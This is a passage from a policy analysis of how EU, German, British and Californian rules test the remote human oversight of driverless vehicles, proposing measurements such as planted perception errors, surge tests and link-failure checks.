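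The keeper also has to check regularly that each driver still drives safely, by accompanying or recording journeys or by using a simulator. This tests the human, which the EU regulation does not require, but the ordinance prescribes no scenes, planted errors or pass mark. It also leaves the checks to the driver's employer, which has a financial interest in keeping its drivers at work.

The vehicle must detect a lost connection and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without endangering others. The authority has to check this under real conditions in the operating area. It also has to consider whether places with poor coverage, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, are suitable at all. On-site checks are valuable because the Minneapolis and Modena measurements showed that a connection can change considerably from one street corner to the next.

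The keeper must store latency and bandwidth data from the entire remote drive. After a crash, a near miss or a lost connection, the Federal Motor Transport Authority receives data covering at least the ten seconds before and after the event. The required data include speed, position and commands but, as in the EU, not the video that the driver saw.

### Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, it provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems, a broader duty than answering the cars' requests. Regulations under the Act have to set the details, and the government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

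BSI, the British national standards body, offers companies guidance in *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887), which deals with people who monitor, assist or take over driving from elsewhere. Its topics include choosing and training operators, assessing and maintaining their competence, and designing their workstations. A companion document, BSI Flex 1886, covers the remote operation systems. The human factors guide currently applies to development testing and advanced trials, and was not written for large commercial fleets. A company can follow it without anyone outside the company having tested its operators.

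California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe. Companies must test first with a safety driver on board and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for cars and other light vehicles. Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet new standards for licences, permits and training.

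Evidence about wrong answers from remote assistants would belong in the safety case. The DMV's announcement does not mention a test of the assistants' accuracy, and driving 50,000 miles would be a poor substitute. If a car requested help once every 50 miles, that distance would produce 1,000 answers. With an error rate of one in 10,000, those answers would most likely contain no mistakes, even though the same rate would mean several mistakes a week in a large fleet.

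Several of the new rules do address problems from real incidents:

- **Calls from emergency workers:** companies must respond within 30 seconds.
- **Emergency zones:** local officials can declare an area closed, and companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave it.
- **Stranded cars:** companies have to report when vehicles become immobilized, along with system failures and hard braking.
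- **Traffic violations:** since 1 July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm summary Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The 30-second rule would help an officer who finds a robotaxi in front of an ambulance. The rule doesn't apply to requests from the cars, so a company could answer every police call on time while hundreds of cars waited at dark traffic lights. The two-minute rule has a similar gap. A company can order a car to leave at once, but the car may still be waiting for someone to confirm that it can cross the junction.

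The reports on stranded cars should show such a surge afterwards. The DMV can then restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. It can also demand information about traffic violations and risky behaviour, according to Covington. It can therefore ask what a remote assistant saw and answered in a case like the one in Austin. A California State Assembly background paper (2026) for a June hearing on the rules calls these changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

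### What an audit can miss

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, as quoted earlier, holds that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. An auditor who accepts that has little reason to measure how often remote assistants are wrong. The auditor can still check useful things, such as whether staff have completed their training, whether the company logs its requests and whether it has a plan for a failed connection. But a company could pass all these checks and still have a car act on a remote assistant's wrong answer, as happened in Austin.

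The EU's audit of safety management has a similar limit. It checks whether the manufacturer has processes for finding and fixing problems, and the certificate lasts up to three years. These processes matter, especially after a company discovers a mistake, but they are only indirect evidence that a person overseeing vehicles remotely can tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

*Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Zumkehr, Scherwey and Hanachi, 2026) describes a Swiss project in which universities, a vehicle testing centre and companies set out to define and validate minimum requirements for remote operation. The project began in April 2023, and its research report appeared in February 2025.

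### The measurements that would answer the question

Four measurements would test the three conditions for meaningful oversight fairly directly. The table compares them with the EU regulation, the German remote-driving ordinance and the DMV's announcement of California's rules.

| Measurement | EU | Germany, remote driving | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often operators catch planted perception errors | Not required | Regular checks of drivers, but no planted errors | Training and permits; no such test announced |
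| How often the vehicle rejects wrong advice | Override tests, but no rejection rate | Separate emergency braking system, but no rejection rate | Safety case; no such test announced |
| Answer times during a surge | Not required | Not required; each driver has one vehicle | 30-second limit for calls from emergency workers only |
| Behaviour when the link fails | Authority must check | Authority must check on site | No specific test announced |

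Link failure is the only one of the four that the European and German rules clearly require authorities to check. It is also the easiest to test, because the tester can cut the connection and watch what the vehicle does. Measuring human judgement takes more work, but the operator of a large fleet could do it.

**Planted errors.** Suppose a company inserts 300 false scenes into its operators' ordinary work, as suggested earlier. If the operators catch all 300, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 100 errors of that kind, because operators who missed one in 100 would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). With one planted error for every 50 ordinary requests, the test would need 15,000 ordinary requests. The 40-car fleet in the earlier staffing example, with 40 requests an hour, would generate those in about 16 days of round-the-clock service.

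Track tests can check whether a car rejects wrong advice from a remote operator. The operator could approve a path through a dummy pedestrian, tell the car that a red light is green, or deny that a school bus has its signals on. Testers should report the results for each error separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. For example, a car that always refused to hit the dummy but always accepted the wrong answer about the bus would have an average rejection rate of 50% across those two tests.

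To test how staff handle a surge, a company could replay the requests from an ordinary day at ten times the normal rate, with the usual number of staff on duty. The slowest answers would matter more than the average. The company should also count wrong answers, because staff may well keep up with the queue by looking less carefully.

### The case against fixed limits

A regulator could turn these measurements into pass marks, such as catching 95% of planted errors or answering within 30 seconds. But a catch rate depends heavily on the scenes the tester chooses. The same operators might catch 98% of missed pedestrians in daylight and 40% at night in the rain, so a company that picked its own scenes could pass almost any mark.

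A fixed pass mark for operators' accuracy could also penalise improvements in the car's software. Suppose a car sends operators 90 easy questions and ten hard ones, and they get 99% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 97%. If better software then answers all the easy questions correctly, the operators' accuracy falls to 80%, even though they are no worse at the task and there are fewer mistakes in total.

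Limits on answer time encourage people to click before they have understood the scene. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, a correct answer after 40 seconds is better than a wrong one after ten.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how often cars send questions to operators. The EU regulation gives manufacturers a guideline limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. If each car sends one question an hour and operators answer one in 10,000 wrongly, they will give 1,000 wrong answers in 10 million hours. If just one of those causes a death, wrong answers alone reach the limit. If each car sent ten questions an hour, the error rate would have to be one-tenth as high to keep the same level of safety, assuming that the questions are equally dangerous.

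These arguments weigh against a single pass mark for human judgement, but not against measuring it. A regulator could prescribe the test scenes and the method, require separate results for each type of question, and make each company justify its results in its safety case. It could then refuse to let remote staff answer particular questions, such as those about school buses, until the company had a second check. Fixed requirements work better for link failure and for delay in remote driving. A vehicle that does not stop safely when the link fails should fail the test, and the danger from delay grows predictably with the distance the vehicle travels during it.

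Germany's remote-driving ordinance provides for revising its limits by requiring every vehicle keeper to commission independent research on road safety, the effects on the remote driver and whether the requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration and goes to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, the state authority and BASt, the federal road research institute. The ordinance expires on 30 November 2030, so the final report on any vehicle registered after November 2027 will arrive too late to influence its replacement, although the yearly interim reports may still help.
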